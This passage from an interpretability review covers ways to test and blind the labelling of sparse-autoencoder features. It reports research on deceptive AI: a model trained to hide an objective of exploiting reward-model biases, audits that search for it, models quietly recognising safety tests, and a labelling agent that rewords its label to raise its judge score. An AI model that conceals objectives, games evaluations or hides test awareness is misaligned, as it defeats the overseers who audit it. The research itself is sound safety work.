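A feature that doesn't respond to individual words might still respond to a longer pattern of wording. Ma and colleagues therefore used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to analyse up to 20 of the remaining features from each configuration. They gave Gemini the tokens that most activated each feature and some of the reasoning text, and it generated a hypothesis about the pattern the feature detected.

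It then wrote two kinds of counterexample. In each round, it produced five texts that followed the pattern without containing reasoning, and five paraphrases of activating text that kept the reasoning but changed its form. If M is the feature's highest activity on the original reasoning samples, the researchers counted

- a text without reasoning as a false positive if its activity was above 0.5M
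- a paraphrase as a false negative if its activity was below 0.05M.

The search ended when Gemini had found at least three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds. Gemini then used all the evidence to judge whether the feature was genuine.

It classified none of the 248 features from the main configurations as genuine, and marked 236 of those verdicts as high-confidence. It also rejected all 126 features from the other eight configurations.

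Some of the counterexamples are convincing. One feature was strongly active on a solution that began by considering how many marbles a girl had. In Gemini's tests, it was equally active on "First, I need to wipe the table", but not on a paraphrase of the marble problem that added 7 and 2 without "First, I need to". The label "reasoning" is therefore hard to defend. Another feature was active on "to" in phrases of purpose or necessity, and also responded to a recipe for chocolate cake. Someone looking for goals could easily have labelled it "forming a plan".

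Other counterexamples are weaker because it is debatable whether they belong in the category Gemini assigned them to. One text supposedly without reasoning describes someone working out whether their car tyres need air by looking up the recommended pressure and trying to tell which tyre looks low. The problem is mundane, but solving it arguably takes reasoning. Some of the paraphrases have the opposite fault, in that they may lack the reasoning they were supposed to keep. One turned a passage in which the writer decided how to answer a question about progress in AI into a few statements about recent advances in generative AI. If the paraphrase removed the reasoning, a genuine reasoning feature should have been inactive on it.

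Refuting the label "reasoning" also doesn't make Gemini's alternative correct. Gemini explained one feature as responding to a fixed set of words, including "birds", "eggs", "interface", "tax" and "sharing". The feature may respond to the vocabulary of school exercises, but it may also be polysemantic, or Gemini may have missed the real pattern, so the new label also needs to be tested against a rival label.

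### The case for reasoning features

Researchers who reported reasoning features used more than differences in activity to identify them. Galichin and colleagues (2025), whose work Ma and colleagues discuss, defined a vocabulary of reasoning and looked for features that respond selectively to it. Three other groups that Ma and colleagues cite steered features they had found by comparing texts, and reported longer reasoning and greater confidence in the model's answers. These steering results are evidence that the features affect behaviour, which top-activating examples alone can't provide.

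Ma and colleagues reply that a feature for the word "wait" could have the same effects. Raising it makes the model write "wait" more often, and a model that has just written "wait" is likely to reconsider its last step. The feature would then trigger reasoning without representing it. This explanation is plausible and compatible with the other groups' results. Those groups could fairly answer that a feature that makes a model check its work is interesting whatever it represents. Ma and colleagues accept that such features can be useful for controlling a model.

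The two sides have not tested exactly the same features. Ma and colleagues used an SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and Gemini rejected all 40 features they gave it from that SAE. But they chose their candidates by Cohen's d, not by Galichin and colleagues' method, so the features that Galichin and colleagues identified may not have been among them. Seven of Gemini's 12 less confident verdicts in the main configurations also concern this SAE, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is the only one of the three models trained specifically to reason.

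Ma and colleagues' own steering experiment settles very little. They raised three features in one model and measured its accuracy on two benchmarks.

| Feature | Mathematics competition problems (26.7% without steering) | Graduate science questions (37.9% without steering) |
|---|---|---|
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract describes these changes as minimal, although in one case accuracy on the science questions fell by 24 percentage points, to below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The steering may therefore often have prevented the model from giving a usable answer. The experiment also didn't lower any features. If a feature contributes to reasoning, removing it should make the model reason worse, while raising it far above its normal level could disrupt the model for many other reasons.

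Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features that researchers choose by comparing texts. They don't rule out features that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning that is spread over many features. Their use of short excerpts may limit the conclusion further. A 64-token excerpt covers very little of the solution to a hard mathematics problem, and if most excerpts came from the beginning, the comparison would favour features that respond to how people and models introduce their reasoning.

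### Whether a genuine feature could have passed

A result of 0 out of 248 is impressive only if the procedure would have passed a genuine feature. Researchers usually check this with a positive control, which here would be a feature already known to deserve its label, but Ma and colleagues report none.

Suppose five of the 248 features were genuine. If the procedure passes 90% of genuine features, the chance that it would reject all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If it passes only 20% of them, the chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The result could therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on the pass rate for genuine features, which nobody has measured.

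The number could be low because Gemini was asked to find failures, which gave it an expectation of its own. A falsifier who expects a verbal cue may see one in a feature for deception, just as a labeler who expects deception may see it in a feature for the word "secretly". The measurements partly protect against this, because no expectation can make an inactive feature active, but expectations can still affect the final verdict and the decision about whether a text contains reasoning.

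A useful but imperfect label could also fail under the stopping rule. Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample. If a label withstood 90% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least three successes in 50 would be 89% for each kind and 79% for both. Probably very few labels for real features would withstand more than 90% of attempts. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, is also weakly active on other bridges.

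However, the speed of the search suggests that most of the "reasoning" labels were much worse than this. For the 153 features with published figures, 75% of the searches ended within two rounds, which means at least three of ten attempts of each kind had succeeded. A label that withstood 90% of attempts would fail this quickly only about 0.5% of the time. Gemini could learn from its earlier attempts, so they weren't independent, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Probably few if any of the candidates detect reasoning as such, although the figure of zero is less certain than it looks.

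Researchers could easily add a positive control by running the same procedure on the bridge feature. Gemini would write texts that don't mention the bridge but might activate the feature, and paraphrases that describe the bridge without naming it. If the procedure rejected "Golden Gate Bridge" as readily as "reasoning", the thresholds would be too strict. Including an abstract feature as well would make the control better, because "reasoning" has much less definite boundaries than a bridge.

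Researchers should also report the share of attempts that broke the label, since a verdict alone doesn't distinguish 3 successes in 6 from 3 in 50. They should test the rival label with the same number of attempts. If "reasoning" fails on 40% of them and "planning phrases" on 35%, researchers shouldn't have much confidence in either label.

In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera proposes a way to deal with the stopping problem. The method compares a model's behaviour with and without a feature on one input after another, and turns the results into an e-value, a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the feature is unnecessary. In that case, the e-value has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test continues. Researchers can therefore stop when they like without increasing the rate of false findings.

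The method also corrects for testing many features. If k of m features are accepted, each must have an e-value of at least m/(αk) to keep the expected share of false findings at or below α. With 100 features and α = 0.05, a single accepted feature would need an e-value of 2,000, while 20 accepted features would each need 100. Khera tried the method on a synthetic task with known answers, which makes a positive control possible. But the method tests whether the model needs a feature, not whether the feature's label is right, so a feature for the word "wait" could pass whatever its label if the model needed that word.

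### Breaking a label by steering

Some labels fail only when researchers change the feature. If "AI self-disclaimer" describes what a feature causes, strengthening the feature should produce more disclaimers, or at least not remove them. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports the opposite for a feature with this label in a small Qwen model. Before steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. The disclaimers became rarer as the researchers strengthened the feature, and disappeared at the strongest setting.

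At a setting about half as strong, the model sometimes answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead. In a Gemma model, steering down a feature with a similar label replaced the disclaimers with a voice that spoke as "we". Each label reasonably described the text that activated its feature, but it didn't predict the feature's effect at every strength.

The study arranges such tests in a grid, with what the researchers steer (a single feature, several features together or a random direction) on one side and how strongly they steer it on the other. A typical check of a label uses only one cell, in which a single feature is steered at one moderate strength. An attempt to break the label can test other cells, where steering may have a different effect.

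In the Qwen model, for example, the researchers lowered three features related to philosophy, disclaimers and wonder. Recipes and instructions for changing a tyre stayed intact when any one feature was lowered, but became sentences full of placeholders when all three were lowered together. Someone who had only tested the features separately would have had no reason to suspect that they contributed to recipes.

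Strong steering can damage any model, so the researchers also tested random directions that disturbed the model's activity by the same amount. Placeholders appeared in 7 of 72 answers when they lowered the three features, but in only 6 of 2,400 with the random directions, so the size of the disturbance alone can't explain the result.

The finding about voices is less secure. In the Qwen model, only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent. Steering another feature made the model break down in a way that first looked like the same kind of switch. The usual checks for broken text, which look for loops and unusual lengths, missed some sets of answers whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. A search through the 50 top-ranked features in the Qwen model found no further coherent switch, apparently because settings strong enough to change the model's style also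 degraded its text. Researchers who steer strongly enough to find such a switch therefore need to check that the model still produces coherent text.

### Labelling agents and the scores they receive

Writing counterexamples by hand takes time, so Parkhamchuk and Payne built their agent to have the labeller write them automatically. They first reviewed the labels that Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, had produced for the first 50 features of an SAE for the model Gemma 2 2B. They judged that 19 of the 50 labels (38%) failed at least one of their criteria.

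| Main fault | Labels |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Described the input when the feature seemed to be about the next word | 7 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

Of the labels counted in the 38%, three were accurate but hard to read and only two were wrong about the basic facts, so fewer than 38% of the labels were false. The sample is also small, and the reviewers chose their own criteria.

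The agent could sample weaker activations, steer the model, write test sentences and revise its label. It did better on some features where Delphi had failed. For one of them, Delphi's label was about the word "on", while the agent found that the feature responded to nouns related to television. But the agent's average explanation score was no higher than Delphi's.

| Labels written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding score | Average |
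|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| The agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

*Averages for 27 features.*

The human experts could also write test prompts and steer the model, yet their labels scored lowest overall and were the best for only one feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne's summary makes the gap look larger than it is, because it compares the experts' detection score of 58% with the other methods' averages of 82% and 84%.

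The experts may have written poor labels, or the judge, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, may have misapplied good ones. For one feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", with a detection score of 97.5%. The experts' label, which also included "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. If the feature is active on all three phrases, the experts' label is more accurate but gives the judge more phrases to check. Another label had worked in manual tests but scored only 30.5%, well below chance, which suggests that the judge caused at least part of the problem.

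The scores also influenced how the agent behaved. In one run, it tested four theories about a feature, then spent 45 attempts rewording its label to gain 2%, without investigating further. It rarely used steering because steering didn't improve the score, even though it could have shown that a feature was about the next word. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that a simple script beat both Delphi and the agent by trying several labelling strategies and keeping the highest-scoring result.

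An agent that can refute its own label may therefore have little reason to do so if it scores higher by leaving the label alone. The designers could instead reward it for finding inputs that distinguish two labels, or have a second agent attack the first one's label. Parkhamchuk and Payne tried neither. An attacker rewarded only for refutations would have the same bias as Gemini in the reasoning study, so the designers would need to include some correctly labelled features among its targets and penalise it for rejecting those labels.

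The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. Running it on all 16,384 features of one SAE would cost about $6,400 to $28,000, before paying for a second agent. Researchers with a limited budget could start with features where a wrong label would matter most, such as any they intend to report as a model's goals.

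## Blinded labelling and blind audits

Adversarial relabelling tests a label after someone has chosen it. Blinding comes earlier and hides from the labeler which answer the researchers expect. A labeler who doesn't know that a team suspects deception may still write "deception" for a feature that responds to the word "secretly", but the team's suspicion won't be the reason. Blinding can also make attacks on labels fairer, because an attacker who can't tell doubtful labels from well-established ones has less reason to reject a particular label.

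### What researchers can hide

Researchers' expectations can influence which inputs they choose, which features they select, how they word a label and when they stop checking it. Hiding one piece of information usually addresses only some of these influences.

| Hidden from the labeler | What this prevents | How expectation can still enter |
|---|---|---|
| The suspected goal | Wording a label to match the suspicion, or accepting it early because it matches | The researchers chose the texts and features with the goal in mind |
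| The model's training history | Inferring a goal from what the developers rewarded | The labeler may assume that a model under investigation has something wrong with it |
| Whether a feature is a candidate or a decoy | Reading more into the features that a search selected, or checking them less carefully | The labeler may see goals in both kinds of feature |
| The dataset | Relying on what the source usually contains | The text may reveal its source, and someone still chose it |
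| The first labeler's answer | Copying that answer or moving towards it | Both labelers may have the same expectations and see the same examples |

Blinding the labeler can't undo a biased choice of inputs, such as a collection that contains only text about deception. To reduce this problem, someone who doesn't know the hypothesis could choose the texts, or the team could record the feature's activity on a general collection of text.

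Blinding can also be partial. Annotators in the BERT study were told the corpus but not which sets were random.

The person who sorts finished labels into goal labels and other labels should also be blind to which features the team suspects. The labels "goal-related" and "strategic concealment" are borderline, and a sorter who knows the suspected features may count these as goal labels only for those features.

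### Blind analysis in physics

Physicists have a more systematic version of this idea, called blind analysis. Someone modifies the data so that the scientists don't know their actual results until they have mostly completed the analysis (Stanford News, 2015). MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) argued in *Nature* that other sciences should use blind analysis more. They define it as making all analytical decisions and fixing any errors in the programs before seeing the relevant results (quoted by Christensen).

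Blinding addresses biases that come from a researcher's motives. In a passage quoted by Inside Higher Ed, MacCoun and Perlmutter mention the desire to support one's own theory, to be first to report something, and to avoid publishing odd results. They point out that such biases can be unconscious and can affect people who are sincerely looking for the truth.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether steering a feature makes a model lie more often. The model gives 100 answers with steering and 100 without. Each set contains 20 clear lies and 10 answers that might be lies. A researcher who expects an effect might count the doubtful answers as lies only when they came from the steered model, and report rates of 30% and 20%. If a program mixes the answers and hides their source, the researcher has to apply one rule to all of them. The two rates will then be equal, whether or not the doubtful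 answers count as lies.

The Bayesian Spectacles post *Flexible Yet Fair*, which discusses blind analysis in psychology, explains that one person can't do a blind analysis alone, because the person who plans the analysis must not also disguise the data. In feature labelling, a program could disguise the features by giving each one a random number and mixing the candidates with decoys. It would reveal which were which only after the labeller had submitted every label. The team would also need to decide beforehand which labels count as goals and when to exclude a feature, so that they couldn't change these rules after seeing the result.

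MacCoun and Perlmutter also argue that blinding exposes researchers to unexpected patterns, which can encourage creativity and closer scrutiny of a theory. When labelling features, someone who doesn't know the team is looking for concealment might describe the feature that responds to "That's an excellent question" as a polite opening, which is a rival label the team should consider.

### Two blinded ratings

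Interpretability researchers have used blinding mostly to compare methods, not to test goal labels. A 2023 study of a one-layer language model is an early example. One of its authors rated SAE features and neurons while blinded. The blinding presumably hid which were which, since the team had reason to hope that the features would be easier to interpret.

The team divided each feature's or neuron's range of activity into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from each, so that the annotator would not see only the strongest activations. The annotator proposed an interpretation and scored it out of 14, based on confidence in it, how well it fitted the active tokens and the effect on the output, and how specific it was. The ratings covered 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means that the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis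 for a typical neuron.

This is a large difference. In the BERT study, by contrast, annotators usually found a pattern in a neuron's top examples. The wider range of examples probably explains part of the contrast, but the models and the standards for what counts as a pattern also differed.

The blinding may have been incomplete, because an annotator who saw one set of examples with a clear theme and one without could guess which came from a feature. A high score also doesn't show that an interpretation is right. Confidence and specificity account for up to 6 of the 14 points, and a labeler with a strong expectation could write a confident, specific label whether or not it was correct. Under this rubric, "intends to deceive" might score higher than a cautious label like "words of secrecy, or possibly deception".

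Zhou and colleagues ran a blinded pilot study in 2026 with more raters. They compared three ways of making pictures that show what a feature in the vision model DINOv3 responds to. MACO adjusts an image until it strongly activates the feature. DiffExplainer searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce activating pictures. Their own method, EnergyDPS, uses the feature's activity to guide the generator directly.

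Four people and two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, saw four pictures from each method for each of 100 randomly chosen features. Nobody told them which method had made the pictures, and the pictures had no text labels. The raters described what the four pictures had in common and scored how clear it was from 1 to 4.

| Measure | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
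| Clarity, scored by people | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| Clarity, scored by GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Clarity, scored by Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |
| Variation between descriptions | 0.2917 | 0.2643 | 0.2505 |

The last row measures how much the raters' descriptions differed in meaning, giving more weight to descriptions with high clarity scores. EnergyDPS did best on every measure. Its lead in clarity is substantial, but raters' descriptions varied only about 5% less for EnergyDPS than for DiffExplainer.

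Zhou and colleagues note that pictures made by maximising a feature's activity, as MACO does, often contain fine-grained artefacts. A rater familiar with the three methods might therefore recognise MACO's pictures even when the method's name is hidden. The study also had no correct answers to compare the descriptions with, and six raters can agree on a wrong description. Still, asking people and models to describe features in their own words before they see any existing label would work equally well for suspected goal features.

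### A decoy test

In a decoy test, the labeler receives features that the researchers suspect represent goals, mixed with decoys that they have no particular reason to suspect. Suppose a team mixes 20 candidates with 80 decoys. A labeler who doesn't know which are which labels all 100, and a second person, also blind, decides which labels name a goal. The second person finds goal labels on 12 of the candidates (60%) and 40 of the decoys (50%).

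If the team had labelled only the candidates, 12 goals in 20 features might have seemed an impressive result. But the labeler also found goals in half the features that nobody suspected, so a goal label from this labeler means very little. The difference of 10 percentage points could easily be chance. Its standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 20 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 80) ≈ 0.12

which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −14 to +34 percentage points.

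The decoys also make it possible to estimate how many of the 12 labels are right. Assume that no decoy represents a goal, that the labeler recognises every real goal, and that the labeler mislabels other candidates as often as decoys. If g is the share of candidates that are real goals, the expected share with goal labels is

g + 0.5 × (1 − g)

Setting this equal to 0.6 gives g = 0.2, or four real goals among the 20 candidates, so the other eight goal labels would be mistakes. The confidence interval is so wide that the number of correct goal labels could be anything from none to all 12. If the labeler had labeled only 4 of the 80 decoys as goals, the same calculation would suggest that nearly all 12 were right.

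Using 800 decoys instead of 80 would reduce the standard error only from 0.12 to 0.11, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few candidates. The team would need about 120 candidates and 480 decoys for a difference of 10 points to be statistically significant.

The result also depends on how the team chooses the decoys. If the candidates all respond to stories about liars and the decoys respond to punctuation, the candidates will receive more goal labels even if the labeler is only reacting to the topic. Better decoys would respond to similar text but be unlikely to represent goals. If the team suspects that a particular stage of training gave the model a goal, it could run the same search on the model from before that stage and use the features it finds as decoys. Some decoys might still represent goals, and then the rate of goal labels among decoys would overstate how often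 the labeler is wrong.

To check whether the blinding worked, the team can ask the labeler to pick the 20 features most likely to be candidates. A labeler guessing at random would pick four candidates on average, and eight or more only about 2% of the time. A labeler who picks 12 has probably worked out what the team is looking for, and a higher rate of goal labels among the candidates might then reflect that knowledge.

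### Labelers that receive no hypothesis

If researchers don't ask an automatic labeler about a particular goal, they don't give it a suspicion to confirm. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are a recent attempt to describe a model's internal activity in this way. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built them for several Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA describes all the activity at one layer and one token rather than a single feature.

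It consists of two language models. One, the verbalizer, turns the list of activity values h into a text, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into a list ĥ. Training rewards texts that let the reconstructor recover the original values. The fraction of variance explained measures how well this works:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activity. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1, and one that always predicts the average has an FVE of 0. The NLAs for the Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

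The verbalizer always receives the same general instruction to describe the activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues contrast this with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer a researcher's question about internal activity. An oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can guess a plausible answer from the question alone. In their tests, simple changes of wording shifted oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. In one pair of questions, the researchers asked why the assistant had answered as it did and whether it had answered that way out of ethical concern, and only the second question suggests a motive.

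Expectations also enter an NLA through its training. Before training it on reconstruction, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read about half a page of instructions and then list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a piece of text. They trained the verbalizer to imitate these lists. They acknowledge that the instructions are deliberately leading and inevitably introduce unknown biases. To limit these biases, they mostly used ordinary text instead of conversations, where Claude might have had more preconceptions about what an assistant was thinking.

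Other researchers tested how much these first guesses matter by training NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model. When they added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every guess, the sentence disappeared early in the reconstruction training, so this training can apparently remove a useless addition. When they replaced the guesses with implausible ones, the final NLA still had an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal version. But a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal version, so a good FVE doesn't show that an explanation is true.

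NLAs for larger models make fewer mistakes, but still many. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the Opus 4.6 NLA's explanations often contained false claims about the input text, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations. For a passage about Korean history, an explanation included a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Readers can check all these claims against the text, but the accuracy of claims about a model's intentions may be quite different.

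A case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how easily a reader could turn an explanation into a goal label. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the tool's different answer. The NLA explanations referred to deception only at the token where Claude gave the answer, not before it. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A second method supported a simpler account, in which the model had already calculated 491 and relied on that more than on the tool. A reader who was looking for deception and saw only the explanation at the answer might have accepted deception as the goal without checking further.

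They also made a comparison somewhat like a decoy test. To see whether Claude recognised safety and ability tests without saying so, they had a grader look for signs of this in NLA explanations of both test and ordinary transcripts. The grader flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts (4%), both of them conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 sets of tests. Comparing these higher rates with the rate for ordinary transcripts makes them much more informative. But with only 50 ordinary transcripts, two flags would be quite compatible with a true rate of 10%, so a rate just above 5% on a set of tests is weak evidence.

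Researchers can also use NLA explanations to label SAE features. In a small test described on a forum, a language model labelled each feature using either NLA explanations of the feature's top five examples or, as in the standard method, the examples themselves. The author scored labels for 40 features of the model Gemma 3 27B by detection, fuzzing and whether each label was more similar to text that activated the feature than to text that didn't. Both methods scored close to chance.

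This is weak evidence against either method, because the author wrote the labels from the top five examples but tested them on the next ten. For one feature, the three strongest examples were about the online shop Redbubble, while later ones included a software release note and an article about an Indian bandit. No short label could have covered both groups well. Standard labels have also scored much better in other tests, which suggests the scoring was part of the problem.

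The two kinds of label differed in vocabulary. Labels based on NLA explanations tended to describe sentence structure, with phrases such as "truncated phrases requiring completion", while the standard labels named concrete words and subjects. The instructions for the first guesses had told Claude to think about predicting the next word, and listed sentence structure as the first type of pattern to consider. The NLA's labels may partly reflect those instructions, even though nobody gave it a hypothesis about any feature.

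### Searching for an objective nobody has disclosed

A blind audit hides the answer from everyone investigating, not only from the person who writes the labels. Marks and colleagues built a model with a hidden objective and had teams search for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used a Claude Haiku 3.5 version of the model to test AI agents as auditors.

The model was trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford research paper, which listed 52 biases shared by reward models. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training. The supposed biases included a preference for chocolate in recipes and a bias against advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

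Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditing agent because it didn't know about the paper describing the audited model. The agent could question the model and, depending on the version of the test, use an NLA, use an SAE or search the training data. It succeeded if it discovered that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited errors in reward models.

Agents with an NLA could find this root cause without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent noticed chocolate in a recipe and then found NLA explanations that connected it with known biases of reward models. The SAE did not reliably help. It had features for particular biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the general idea of exploiting a reward model, so the labels on these features could all be correct without revealing the objective.

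The researchers who prepared the agents' tools knew the objective, although the agents didn't. They trained the NLA and the SAE at a layer where an earlier study had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned particular biases of the model but not reward models in general. A team auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, so it might do worse with the same tools.

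Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also knew the answer when they designed the grading. They started from an earlier grader and added a clause to give credit for evidence from inside the model. Two of them then graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rules until the automatic grader agreed with them. They kept the rules fixed for every run after that, which follows the principle of blind analysis. The test would be stricter if the two graders hadn't known which tools each agent had used, but they don't report whether they knew.

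The main limitation for studying labels is that the audit graded only the agent's conclusion, not the labels it relied on. An agent can reach the right conclusion despite several wrong labels if it finds one decisive document. The instructions also told the agent to find the cause of the model's misalignment, which implied that there was one to find. To measure how often agents invent an objective, researchers would need to include models without a hidden objective. If agents reported one in 8 of 10 models that had it and in 6 of 10 that didn't, their successes would be much less impressive.

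### Objections to blinding

The most serious objection to blinding is that it discards useful information. A labeler who knows that only the coin gives reward in CoinRun has a good reason to consider the label "coin". In the audit, agents that could search the documents about the fictional Oxford paper often found the root cause almost immediately by searching for "reward model". Permanently withholding such evidence would make an investigation worse.

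Researchers can avoid most of this loss by revealing the context only after the labeler has written a first label and any rival labels that fit. The team saves these, reveals the context, and asks for a second label. Suppose six of 20 candidate features receive goal labels at first and 14 do so afterwards. At least eight of the final goal labels then depend on the context, and readers can decide whether the context justifies them. The model's training records may be enough to do so, but the team's suspicion alone is not.

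Another objection is that blind labelers still have assumptions, and many may share the same ones. For example, the auditing agents that could search all the training data did worse than those that could search only the first stage, which contained the documents about the Oxford paper. Although nobody had suggested it, the agents with full access apparently assumed that misalignment came from later training, so they mostly searched there instead of the first stage.

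Decoys can reveal some shared assumptions. If labelers tend to describe any persuasive text as manipulation, they should do so for similar decoys too. But decoys can't reveal an assumption that affects only the candidates, such as the belief that features that became more active during later training must represent the model's goals. Labelers with different backgrounds, such as a linguist who has never read about deceptive AI, may help here.

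The examples can also reveal the hypothesis. If every set contains people lying to their employers, or questions about the model's hidden goal, a labeler will soon guess that the study is about deception. Drawing examples from general text makes this less likely, but researchers may then find too few examples of a rare feature. They could also give each labeler only a few candidates among many other features, so that no one sees the common theme. If the labeler is a language model, they can start a new session for each feature.

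Language models may also recognise the material from their training data. Sonnet 4.6 was a suitable auditor because it didn't know about the model it was investigating. A later model trained on the published paper could identify the hidden objective from a few recipes with chocolate, so its success would be weak evidence that it could audit an unfamiliar model. Researchers who want to repeat a blind audit therefore need new models with undisclosed objectives, and need to keep those objectives out of future auditors' training data.
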